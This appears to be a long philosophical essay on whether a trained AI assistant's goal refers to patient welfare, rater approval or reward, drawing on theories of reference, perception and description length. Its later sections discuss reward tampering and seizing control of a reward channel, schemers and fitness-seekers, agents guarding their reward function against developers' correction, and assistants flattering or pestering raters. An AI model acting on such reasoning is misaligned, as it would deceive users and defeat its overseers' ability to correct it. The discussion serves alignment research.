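This argument also applies to goals if their contents work the same way. The property the assistant wants would be something like being in a world where the log is full of fives, or being in a world where patients do well. Sharing either property doesn't make things very similar. So even if physicists could define a five very briefly, it wouldn't follow that the goal of getting fives has a much more natural content than the goal of patients doing well.

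The inductive standard doesn't obviously favour reward either. Someone who has seen a cream clear up hundreds of rashes can expect it to clear up the next one, just as someone who has seen polite replies earn five stars can expect the next polite reply to do so. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, makes a parallel point about ethics. We can generalise from the properties of violating Kant's categorical imperative, failing to maximise pleasure and failing to maximise self-interest, so the inductive standard favours each of them over gerrymandered alternatives but not over one another. The same seems true of welfare, approval and reward.

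### Description length in the learner's own concepts

Another option is to measure naturalness by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a goal in the concepts the learner already has. A small change in those concepts can reverse the ranking.

Suppose that patients ask the medical assistant for treatments, and that it grants or refuses each request. Let S mean that the treatment would help, G that the assistant grants the request, and W that the patient gets the better of the two possible outcomes. W is true when the assistant grants a treatment that would help or refuses one that wouldn't, so W is equivalent to "S if and only if G" ("S iff G"). Suppose also that patients are pleased exactly when they get what they asked for, so that approval coincides with G.

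One learner's basic concepts are S and G, and another's are S and W. Each learner has four symbols, its two basic concepts plus "iff" and "not", and each symbol takes 2 bits to encode.

| Basic concepts | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| S and G | G (2 bits) | S iff G (6 bits) |
| S and W | S iff W (6 bits) | W (2 bits) |

Both learners can describe the same situations, but approval is three times as simple as welfare for the first learner, while welfare is three times as simple as approval for the second. If the software logs a five exactly when the patient is pleased, reward is as simple as approval for both learners.

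A theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect description length. The shortest descriptions of a thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, which is the same for everything described, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily be larger than the difference in length between the descriptions of welfare and approval, in which case the theorem doesn't settle which is simpler.

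The ranking then depends on which concepts the assistant has. If it had already learned from medical text a compact way to represent recovery, that would favour welfare, or at least health. But this measure looks circular as a theory of reference. If we say that one of the assistant's basic concepts is about recovery, we have already said what the concept refers to, which is what eligibility was supposed to explain. Williams makes a similar complaint about English, whose vocabulary includes words for reference and truth.

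### What kind of thing is welfare?

The comparisons so far treat welfare as a single property, but philosophers disagree about whether it is one. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want if better informed. On objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

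A list is costly on a measure like Lewis's. Suppose it has n goods whose definitions take g₁, g₂, …, gₙ connectives. Joining them takes another n − 1, so the total is at least

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ + (n − 1)

If each of four goods takes 100 connectives to define, the whole list takes 403, including the three that join the definitions. If pleasure and pain also take 100 each, hedonism needs only a little over 200. The list may also need clauses about how much friendship makes up for a given lack of knowledge. So if the parts are about equally hard to define, welfare is more eligible on a theory that treats it as one property than on a theory that treats it as many.

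However, the simpler theories may be less unified than they seem. The pleasure of a hot bath and the pleasure of finishing a proof may have no feeling in common, in which case pleasure is itself a kind of list. Desire theories rely on a single relation, wanting something that then happens, but "what they would want if they were better informed" is not simple to define. Still, if either theory is right, approval is probably only slightly more natural than welfare, because approval, pleasure and desire are all states of mind. It isn't clear that a patient's judgement of a reply is any simpler than their pleasure.

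Someone who accepts a list theory of welfare can also deny that welfare is disjunctive. Poisons are chemically diverse, but they share an effect, so being poisonous isn't just being arsenic or cyanide or some other poison. Similarly, being good for someone might be a single property that knowledge and friendship share. The list would then contain things that have the property, without defining it.

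If welfare is a list of goods, though, pleasure is a rival candidate too, alongside reward and approval. It would be simpler than welfare, close to it in most ordinary cases, and quite possibly what an assistant's goal referred to. An assistant with that goal might prefer to keep patients comfortable even if they lost some of the other goods on the list.

### Do ethical properties attract reference?

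If being good for someone is a single property, it may be a reference magnet in its own right. Philosophers have defended a similar view about moral wrongness, partly because of thought experiments about disagreement. In Williams's version, the people of Utilitas blame anyone who fails to maximise pleasure, and the people of Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way they could not will as a general law. When the two peoples argue about whether it's wrong to kill one innocent person to save many, they seem to disagree about the same thing. So their words for wrongness must refer to the same property, even though the two peoples use those words differently.

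Dunaway and McPherson (2016), whose account Williams discusses, explain this by eligibility. They treat the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural and argue that moral theory counts as a serious science. On their account, if Kant was right about ethics, the property of violating the categorical imperative is so eligible that even the word used in Utilitas refers to it, although maximising pleasure would fit usage there better.

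Williams replies with the example of a community of egoists, who think the right action is always the one that maximises the agent's own interests. Self-interest plausibly has a basic role in another part of normative theory, in economics or in psychology. If so, it is as eligible as moral wrongness, and it fits the egoists' usage better, so on this account their word for wrongness would refer to failures to maximise self-interest. Williams regards this result as fatal to the account. But a person's self-interest is roughly that person's welfare, so anyone who accepts the objection in this form has a reason to think welfare is highly eligible.

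Approval could qualify in the same way through psychology, and reward through the theory of reinforcement learning, which weakens the case for welfare. Schroeter and Schroeter (2013) raised the general objection to this kind of view that if many rival properties are all basic joints in nature, "being a joint of nature won't help."

One way to break the tie is to adopt van Roojen's (2006) proposal that a property can be more eligible for thoughts within one discipline than within another. Welfare might then be the more eligible referent when the assistant is practising medicine, and reward when it is trying to improve its score. But Schroeter and Schroeter objected that saying which discipline someone is engaged in already involves a claim about what their thoughts are about.

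For Williams, magnetism depends on the role a concept plays in an agent's thinking. The concept of wrongness is tied to blame, since judging that an act is wrong and has no excuse leads people to blame whoever did it. If Kant was right, interpreting the concept as referring to wrongness makes that reaction reasonable, but interpreting it as referring to lost pleasure doesn't. The concept therefore refers to wrongness even for someone with a mistaken moral theory.

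Welfare might have a role of its own in concern for others. If judging something to be good for a patient directly makes the assistant want it for that patient's sake, a similar argument could show that the concept used in that judgement is about welfare, even if the assistant has false beliefs about what is good for people. The argument wouldn't apply to an assistant without such a concept, and it might fail for some assistants that have one. Williams describes two people who both blame others for failing to maximise pleasure. Sally has concluded, after careful thought, that failing to maximise pleasure is wrong. She is mistaken, but her concept still refers to wrongness. Suzy makes the same inference, but as a basic habit that nothing could dislodge, and it isn't determinate what her concept refers to. An assistant would resemble Sally if it had inferred from evidence that five stars usually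 mean a healthier patient, and Suzy if it simply treated five stars as settling what is good for the patient.

Even if welfare is clearly more natural than reward or approval, that might not matter much. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) grants that one community's evaluative predicates may be more natural than another's, but holds that the underlying problem is about action rather than truth or reference. Similarly, an assistant's concept could refer to welfare without leading the assistant to act on it.

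### More than one reward, more than one approval

The alternatives to welfare also cover several properties each. "Reward" might mean the number in the log, the number the algorithm uses in the update, or the grader's verdict that the number is supposed to record. The log and the verdict differ whenever a patient presses the wrong star. The log and the update differ because the algorithm subtracts the average of past rewards before updating, so a five counts for only 0.1 when the average is 4.9, while a four counts for 1 when the average is 3. A system that cared about the logged number would always want fives, whereas one that cared about the number in the update might prefer to keep its average low so that its better replies counted for more.

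"Approval" might mean a patient's immediate reaction or their considered judgement, and a flattering falsehood may win immediate approval but not considered approval. Immediate approval is probably easier to define. Defining considered approval requires saying what the patient would have to learn and how they would then judge, which makes it resemble informed-desire theories of welfare. So the kinds of approval that are plausibly much simpler than welfare are also the ones that differ from it most. If several kinds of reward are about equally natural, eligibility can't determine which of them is the goal's referent, even if all of them are more natural than welfare.

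### Would other minds have the same concepts?

If very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, that might be a sign of naturalness that doesn't depend on physics or on English. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds, human and artificial, will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the structure is there in the world. For example, we might expect almost any mind that studied the Earth to learn something like the concept of a tree.

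Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when such agreement is guaranteed. Two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

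The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example of a natural latent. Two distant parts of the gas are independent given the temperature, and we could work out the temperature from either part. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, it must be a function of any variable that the other agent uses to explain the same observations, X₁ and X₂. This is because the other agent's variable has to carry everything that X₁ and X₂ share, which in the gas includes the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so a concept is sure to translate only if each observation determines it. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

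Reward does very well by this standard. If the software keeps a backup of the log, each copy determines the number, and once the number is known, neither copy provides further information about the other. Some parts of welfare also do fairly well, since a swab and a blood test may each reveal the same infection. But we couldn't infer how a patient's life is going overall from their blood pressure alone or their friendships alone, so welfare in the broad sense fails redundancy over observations like these. This may be the best case for ranking reward above welfare, but it has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on the choice of observations, and an assistant that never encounters the log or its backup has no reason to form a concept that summarises them. Second, a concept that fails the conditions may still be shared, even though no theorem guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell point out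 that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that people share many concepts in practice.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity exaggerate this convergence. Wider networks score higher on many measures even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's data so that its items no longer corresponded to the other's, and recorded how similar the models looked by chance. After this correction,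 the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared.

Gröger and colleagues found significantly more agreement between models about an item's nearest neighbours than chance would produce, even between image models and text models. If two models each pick an item's 10 nearest neighbours from 1,000 items, they should agree on about 1% of them by chance. The models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise attributes much of the dispute to researchers using different criteria for alignment.

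Some of the convergence between models may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity score fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. This suggests much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that three robustly grouped associated concepts, but only one robustly grouped true synonyms. The grouping seems to reflect which words occur together more than a shared grasp of meaning, though the paper leaves the question open.

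Texts that describe patients recovering often also describe them as pleased, so two models could both represent welfare and approval as closely related without either model separating them cleanly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that evidence that models converge on similar internal structures isn't enough to establish what those structures represent. It connects this difficulty to the disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why a representation is about one thing rather than about either that thing or something else that also activates it. A pattern that is active both when patients do well and when they are pleased might represent welfare, approval, or the broader category "welfare or approval".

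The natural abstraction hypothesis is also about the concepts a system uses to model the world, and a system can have a concept without wanting what it stands for. The medical assistant probably needs concepts of its patients' health and of their opinions to predict what they will say and do. If every capable learner acquired both concepts, they would be equally available as the object of its goal.

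## Does being causally closer to training make something the referent?

Even if welfare, approval and reward were equally natural, reward would still be the last of the three to act before the weights change, which might be a reason to think the assistant's goal is about reward. Philosophers of perception have long dealt with a similar argument. Light reaching the eyes is the last event outside the body before someone sees a chair, but they see the chair rather than the light.

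### From a cleared rash to a change in the weights

When the medical assistant gives good advice during training, the advice affects the weights through a chain of events.

| Link | In the example | What can go wrong before the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | The patient's rash clears | The patient thinks it would have cleared anyway |
| The rater's belief | The patient thinks the advice worked | The patient resents the assistant's tone |
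| Approval | The patient is pleased with the assistant | The patient presses the wrong star |
| Recorded label | The form shows five stars | A software fault changes the number |
| Reward | The training software receives a five | The average is already near five, so this five counts for little |
| Update | The weights change so that similar advice becomes likelier | |

Links near the bottom of the table are proximal, or close to the update, and links near the top are distal. Influences can enter the chain partway down. For example, a flattering falsehood enters at the patient's belief, and a software fault enters at the reward. So everything that affects the update must pass through the reward, but much of it bypasses welfare.

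What we perceive is usually a cause of the perception, whereas what we want is usually something the desire might bring about. But suppose that during training, some state inside the assistant leads it to help patients. The effects of acting on that state in one round, such as a recovery and a high reward, determine how strong the state will be in the next. The goal's effects are therefore also causes of its survival. This makes it possible to apply theories of perception to the assistant, although the philosophers who developed them were not writing about AI training.

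### Why a toad sees a worm

When a worm passes a toad, T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active, and the toad usually snaps. Light from the worm forms an image on the toad's retina, which sends signals towards the midbrain. The distality problem is to explain why the cells' activity is about the worm and not about the image, which is causally closer to that activity.

Karen Neander's solution, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, starts from biological function. A perceptual state is about whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The system has that function if natural selection favoured earlier versions of it for responding that way. But the toad's ancestors responded to worms by responding to images of worms, so selection favoured both responses. Neander therefore added that the worm is the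 content because responding to the image was a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, describes the asymmetry in terms of information, with the image carrying information about the worm but not vice versa.

These two versions agree about toads, but they seem to disagree about the medical assistant. On Neander's view, effects carry information about their causes, so the assistant's reward carries information about how the patient fared. The informational version therefore favours welfare over reward. The means-end version favours reward, because training strengthened the assistant's tendency to help patients as a means to reward. Leaving aside what the developers intended, training did not strengthen a tendency to get reward as a means to helping patients. The two versions disagree only about the assistant because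 what strengthens its habits is near the end of its causal chain, whereas what feeds the toad is at the start of its chain.

The informational version can also trace a state's content too far back along the causal chain. Schulte developed a rival theory in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) partly because of this problem. Garson retells Schulte's example of an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red, because toads need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so the toad's visual state would be about potassium, even though Neander thought that such states represent only the visible surfaces of things. The assistant's chain has the same problem, since the patient's recovery carries information about the cream, and the patient's use of the cream carries information about the assistant's diagnosis. The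 assistant's goal might then be about correct diagnoses, whether or not they helped patients.

### When raters and scoring rules vary

Schulte's answer relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a feature of an object while the stimulation it causes varies. For example, a toad's T5(2) cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or, at closer range, 32 degrees. The object is present every time but no single retinal pattern is, so the cells' activity is about the object.

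We can ask whether the assistant's goal state likewise stays tuned to welfare while raters, interfaces and scoring rules vary. Suppose the assistant trains in three clinics. In the first, patients give stars, and in the second, doctors read the conversations and write verdicts. In the third, nobody judges the conversations, and a program checks each patient's blood test a month later. If the same state leads the assistant to help patients in all three clinics, then on Schulte's view it can't be about stars or patients' approval, because those are missing from two of the clinics, while welfare is a factor in all three.

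Reward is also common to all the successes, though. The training software needs a number from every clinic, whereas different views of a worm can produce different signals in the toad's eye. Even if developers used different scales in different clinics, so that no particular number always meant success, every success would still score above its clinic's recent average.

Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* raises this kind of objection to Schulte's account of vision. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it, and a grey one beside it reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. Under light of intensity 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system can see the first surface as white both times by treating the brightest region as white. This gives it colour constancy, but it is responding to a property of the incoming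 light, that one region is brighter than the rest. That property is present every time the system correctly sees white, so constancy is no reason to think the system represents the surface rather than the light. In the assistant's training, an above-average score plays the same part as the brighter region.

Schulte has two further conditions that might help. A perceptual state represents the most natural of the causes that meet the other requirements, where "natural" means roughly "least disjunctive", and if several are equally natural, it represents the most immediate. Balthazar argues that naturalness doesn't settle whether the state represents a surface's colour or a relation between regions of light, because colour is relational too. An electron in the surface absorbs light of a given energy only if that energy matches the gap between two of the electron's possible states. We could instead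 identify colour with a surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, but this disposition has many unlike physical causes, which arguably makes it disjunctive. If reward and welfare are also about equally natural, Schulte's immediacy condition favours reward as the referent of the assistant's goal, even though the theory is meant to explain how perceptions represent things out in the world.

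Balthazar also points out that a capacity for constancy helps only if earlier generations used it while natural selection was shaping the system. An assistant trained only in the first clinic might cope well in the other two, but its history would give no reason to treat welfare, rather than patients' stars, as the referent of its goal. Developers taking this route would have to vary the feedback during training, because varying it only when testing the finished assistant would be too late.

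Garson thinks Schulte's naturalness condition is ad hoc and prefers an older proposal by Fred Dretske, which relies on the ability of some animals to learn new signs of the same thing. A kangaroo rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise them by smell, and later by something else. Since the list of signs is open-ended, the rat's snake-detecting state can be about the snake but not about any fixed list of signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem.

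Dretske's idea suggests looking at which new signs the assistant learns to use. If it reads about a new test of kidney function and begins to take the results into account, although no grader has ever scored it on them, that would suggest its goal is tuned to health. If instead it discovers that a new grader likes short paragraphs and at once starts writing them, whatever the patient needs, that would suggest its goal is tuned to the grader. This approach makes the answer depend on what the assistant would do, and so on fit, and doesn't favour reward merely because reward is close to the update.

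### Past reward to the update

If causal closeness alone decided what a goal was about, the goal would be about the update rather than reward, because the update is closer still. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián describe the same problem in neuroscience, for theories on which a brain state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence on. Suppose a network in the part of the brain that responds to faces is active whenever someone sees a face. The face affects this network only through other neurons, so the network probably depends more strongly on those neurons than on the face. On these theories, it would then represent the neurons. Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem and think it is a good reason to look for a different theory.

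One defence could be to deny that a brain state represents anything the brain's own computations connect to it. Artiga and Sebastián object that this excludes too much, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. A similar rule for AI systems might exclude everything inside the training software. That would prevent the assistant's goal from being about the update, but it would also rule out a goal about reward by definition, even for an assistant that understood the software and took every chance to raise its score.

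So someone who appeals to proximity needs a reason to stop at reward. Writers on AI safety have found several plausible stopping places nearby. The essay on behavioural selection draws a causal graph that runs from a system's actions, through reward, to the influence that the motivation behind those actions will have on the system's behaviour once it is deployed. Redwood Research uses the graph to sort the motivations that training might favour most:

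- Fitness-seekers want influence on deployment or something shortly before it in the graph, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that comes after influence on deployment, and pursue influence as a means to it.
- Kludges combine motivations from earlier in the graph that together lead to behaviour that training favours.

Return directly strengthens an action, which puts it one step closer to training than reward, and the two can conflict. Suppose a patient rates two replies in a conversation separately, and the algorithm credits each rating only to its own reply. In the second reply, the assistant can pester the patient to raise the first rating from 3 to 5, but this annoys the patient, who then rates the second reply 4 instead of 5. Pestering therefore raises total reward for the conversation from 8 to 9 but lowers the return on the second reply from 5 to 4. An assistant that wanted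 reward for the whole conversation would pester the patient, but one that wanted only a high return on its current action would not.

Influence on deployment is closer still to selection. An assistant with this goal would give up reward if doing so made developers more likely to keep it in use with its present motivations. Redwood Research suggests that this goal might even be fitter than reward-seeking, because a system with it would do whatever was needed to persist. Proximity to selection therefore favours return over reward and influence over both. A scheming goal lies beyond the point of selection, and Redwood Research gives a separate reason to doubt that training would produce one. A schemer needs extra reasoning to connect its long-term goal with what training favours, and that reasoning might fade if training never made use of it.

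### Why people don't want only to reproduce

The term "fitness-seeker" suggests a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured human desires because they contributed to reproduction. If a goal were about whatever made selection favour it, all human desires would be about reproduction, even the desire for a warm bath.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau considers the desire for sex, which leads to sex, then conception, then children. Selection favoured the desire only because this sequence sometimes produced children, so the desire has the function of producing each of these results. Yet people often want sex without wanting children. Papineau identifies the object of a desire with the desire's function, so he needs a way to pick one function from the sequence.

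Papineau borrows an idea from Neander about malfunction. The lungs have the function of getting oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles run short, the heart may be at fault. The lungs are at fault if the blood in them isn't picking up oxygen, so oxygenating the blood is their own peculiar function. Similarly, if sex doesn't lead to conception, there may be nothing wrong with the desire that led to it, so Papineau takes sex to be the desire's peculiar function and therefore what it is a desire for.

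Reward does badly on Papineau's test in the case of the medical assistant. When a patient recovers, feels grateful and presses the wrong star, the reward is low, but nothing is wrong with the assistant's goal. Welfare doesn't clearly pass either, because a patient may ignore good advice and stay ill. The assistant is probably most directly responsible for the advice itself. The test therefore keeps us from concluding that the goal refers to reward, but it may imply that the goal is about giving good advice rather than about how patients fare.

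The test also depends on where we draw the boundaries of the system. Papineau says that a signal in a frog's brain may be about flies if we treat it as part of the system that catches them, and about nutrients if we treat it as part of the system that digests them. Likewise, the assistant's goal might be about advice if we treat it as part of the assistant, recovery if we treat it as part of a clinic, and reward if we treat it as part of the training process. Papineau thinks this relativity doesn't arise for creatures with an integrated system of beliefs and desires, because each of their desires aims at a specific result. We don't know whether a trained assistant has such a system, and assuming that it does comes close to assuming that its goal already has a definite object.

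Some philosophers think a mental state can be about whatever made selection favour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, which gain the ability to see red through a mutation. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only for that reason. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the kimu's perceptual state is about the absence of snorf, and Millikan accepts this result. Pietroski finds it incredible, since kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. An assistant that kept helping patients when doing so lowered its reward would be like the kimu with the flag. Someone who accepted Millikan's verdict could still say that the assistant's goal was about reward, but this wouldn't help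 anyone predict its behaviour.

The comparison with evolution has a limit, however. In the chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau explains why selection gave people desires for warmth and sex instead of a single desire to leave descendants. Our ancestors could work out how to get warm, but working out how to leave the most descendants would have been too hard. He imagines "super-rational" beings with no such limits, whose only desire is to pass on their genes. Working out how to get reward may be much easier, particularly for a system that has read about how developers train such systems. The human case shows that people don't necessarily desire what selection favours, but it doesn't show that a trained system couldn't want reward.

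### Learning where reward comes from

Closeness could also matter because of how an agent reasons about its own reward. Cohen and colleagues make this argument about their idealised agent, which has to infer its goal. Their example is a box whose screen shows a number between 0 and 1 according to how well the world is going. A camera points at the screen, and the agent's reward is the number that the camera reads. The agent considers two models:

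- On the distal model, reward is the number on the box.
- On the proximal model, reward is the number that the camera sees.

Both models fit all the agent's past observations equally well, because nothing has ever come between the camera and the box. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward is 1, and the agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees.

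Even an agent that strongly favours the distal model may run the test. Let q be the probability it gives to the proximal model, c the cost of the test, and g what it would gain from controlling the camera if the proximal model were true. The test is worth running when, roughly,

q × g > c

For example, suppose the medical assistant would lose 5 stars by testing its ratings channel, and would gain an extra star in each of 10,000 later conversations by controlling the channel. The test would be worth running if the assistant gave the proximal model a probability above 1 in 2,000.

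The argument depends on six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large bias towards the distal model and against the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap according to both of them.
5. With a wide enough range of actions, the agent can probably do anything that we can't rule out on theoretical grounds, including taking control of its reward.
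6. An advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The last two assumptions support the paper's most alarming conclusion. In an article republished by Startup Daily, Cohen and Hutter add that the agent would keep using energy to protect its camera from asteroids and from people who might interfere, so it would compete with us for all available energy.

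We can question several of these assumptions. An assistant that can only send text to patients may have no easy way to test its ratings channel, and perhaps no way to control it. The third assumption bears most directly on eligibility. A learner with a strong enough preference for models about patients over models about ratings might never run the test, but the calculation above suggests that the preference would have to be extreme when the possible gain is large. Cohen and colleagues also discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, along with their concerns about each. An agent that imitates people, for instance, would interfere only if it expected them to. A myopic agent cares only about the near future, so it has less to gain from controlling its reward. Myopia might make an agent safer without changing what its goal is about, since the agent could still want near-term reward.

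A more basic objection, which also applied to Ring and Orseau's agents, is that the agent is built to want reward and is unsure only where reward comes from. The test shows which event produces the agent's reward, but not whether training would give an assistant the goal of getting reward. Cohen discusses this objection in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, along with whether the comparison with evolution shows that there is nothing to worry about.

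### Judging the future by the present reward function

Some designs would give even an agent that plans explicitly for reward no reason to change how its reward is calculated. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that can alter their own reward function, the rule that turns states of the world into reward. Let Rₖ be the function in force at step k, and sₖ the state of the world at that step. An ordinary agent at step k tries to maximise

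Rₖ(sₖ) + Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

so it can gain by replacing the later functions with more generous ones. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent judge every future state by its present function instead:

Rₖ(sₖ) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

Suppose the medical assistant expects 100 more conversations. If it carries on as before, patients will give it 4 stars on average, for a total of 400. It could instead rewrite the scoring rule to award 5 stars every time and then give careless advice that patients would rate at 2. An ordinary agent values this plan at 500 and chooses it, while an agent that judges plans by its current scoring rule values it at 200 and carries on as before.

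A drawback is that an agent that expects a new function to change its later behaviour has a reason to protect its current function, even from developers who want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe agents that ignore this effect when they plan, and so have no such reason to protect their current function.

The proposal changes the agent's goal from the reward it will receive to whatever the present reward function measures, which is earlier in the causal chain. For the medical assistant, the function measures star ratings. If the assistant could submit fake five-star ratings, the present function would score them as highly as real ones. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the inputs to the reward function. One of their solutions is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Developers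 would then have to identify which of the assistant's internal states were beliefs about its patients' health rather than their ratings.

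## Does reward's closer match with feedback settle the question?

The remaining advantage of reward and approval is that they match the feedback better than welfare does. Under Lewis's theory, a simpler candidate can be the referent even when a rival fits better, so we need to know how much better the match is and how much extra complexity it can outweigh. Learning theory offers a way to measure both fit and complexity in bits.

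### The cost of a mistake

Suppose raters have judged 10,000 of the medical assistant's replies, calling each one good or bad. Alice has the verdicts and wants to send them to Bob, who has the conversations and knows how every patient fared. She could send a rule that predicts the verdicts, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct the rule's mistakes. Her message then has length

L(H) + L(D | H)

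where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, or hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to convey the data (here, the verdicts) to someone who already has the rule. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses this total to choose between hypotheses, and the best one is whichever makes it smallest. A more complicated rule is worth having only if it saves more bits on the verdicts than it adds to the description.

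One rule Alice could send is that a verdict is good when the reply served the patient's welfare. If 5% of the verdicts depart from welfare, correcting this rule costs, per verdict,

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

or about 2,860 bits in all. Another rule is that a verdict is good when the rater approved. If Bob also knew what every rater thought, this rule would leave nothing to correct. Approval would then win unless it took at least 2,860 more bits to describe than welfare.

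Unlike Bob, the assistant has to choose a reply before anyone judges it. A patient might call a good reply bad because of a headache the conversation never mentioned, and no policy could have allowed for that. Only predictable errors give the assistant a reason to follow approval instead of welfare. Suppose 1% of all judgements are errors it can predict exactly, such as those by patients with colds who want antibiotics, and another 4% are errors that look random. The approval rule then leaves 400 errors unexplained among the other 9,900 judgements.

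| Bits needed for the verdicts | If every error is foreseeable | If errors in 1% of judgements are foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare rule | 2,864 | 2,864 |
| Approval rule | 0 | 2,417 |
| Penalty for using welfare | 2,864 | 447 |

The penalty falls to about 450 bits, roughly the size of 56 characters of plain text, so even a modest advantage in simplicity could outweigh it.

Alice could also send the welfare rule with an exception for antibiotics, which would save the same 447 bits if the 100 foreseeable errors all involve antibiotics for colds. This beats the plain welfare rule if the exception takes fewer than 447 bits to describe, and it beats approval if the exception is shorter than approval's extra length. The exception has to follow a pattern, because listing the 100 errors one by one would take about 800 bits.

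### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the assistant always knows which reply would serve the patient, that it foresees some errors perfectly and the rest not at all, and that the random errors are independent. It also leaves out L(H), the lengths of the rules, which depend on the language Alice and Bob use. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the choice between fully general two-part codes, like the choice between programming languages, changes the total by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 447 bits.

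The penalty for using welfare also grows in proportion to the number of judgements, while the lengths of the rules stay the same. With a million judgements, the penalty would be about 44,700 bits. So if any errors remain predictable, enough feedback will outweigh any fixed advantage welfare has in simplicity.

The foreseeable share of errors is also unlikely to stay at 1%. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models commonly ignored false labels in their prompts, while larger models detected the pattern and produced more falsehoods. As the assistant improves, it may likewise foresee errors that once looked random. Training also changes which replies people judge. If flattering falsehoods get good verdicts, the assistant will produce more of them, and a larger share of the verdicts will be wrong.

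Training a neural network differs from choosing a message for Bob in a more basic way, because no step of training involves writing down a hypothesis and counting its bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that encoding a network's weights requires rounding them, and that the choice of precision affects the balance between the two parts of the message. They use a different code, in which Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice sends the verdicts in batches, without ever sending a rule, and both retrain after each batch, so later batches take fewer bits as the networks' predictions improve. The measure of the network's complexity is the number of extra bits she sends compared with using the fully trained network from the start. In tests on two standard image collections, this measure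 had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error.

By that standard, a concept scores well if a network can learn it from few verdicts, however long its description in physical terms. But Yang and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether reasoning from simplicity applies at all to networks large enough to memorise their training data. The score is therefore a rough guide to what training might produce, and 447 bits is not an estimate for any real system.

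### Why a learner might stop at welfare

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how a system might learn to pursue human values from flawed labels. The system would first learn to predict large amounts of unlabelled data, and in doing so might acquire a simple representation of human values, as it would of any natural abstraction. Developers would then train it on feedback, which they use as a proxy for human values. The system could score well by using its representation of human values as a proxy for that feedback, and if the labels were noisy enough, it might never discover that a model of the labelling process would score even better.

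This works only if the labels are good enough to direct the system to human values, but not so informative that it can work out how people produce them. Wentworth conceded that labels meeting both conditions might not exist. The essay gives a probability of about 70% that systems trained for prediction acquire a simple representation of human values and, if they do, 10–20% that the rest of the scenario follows.

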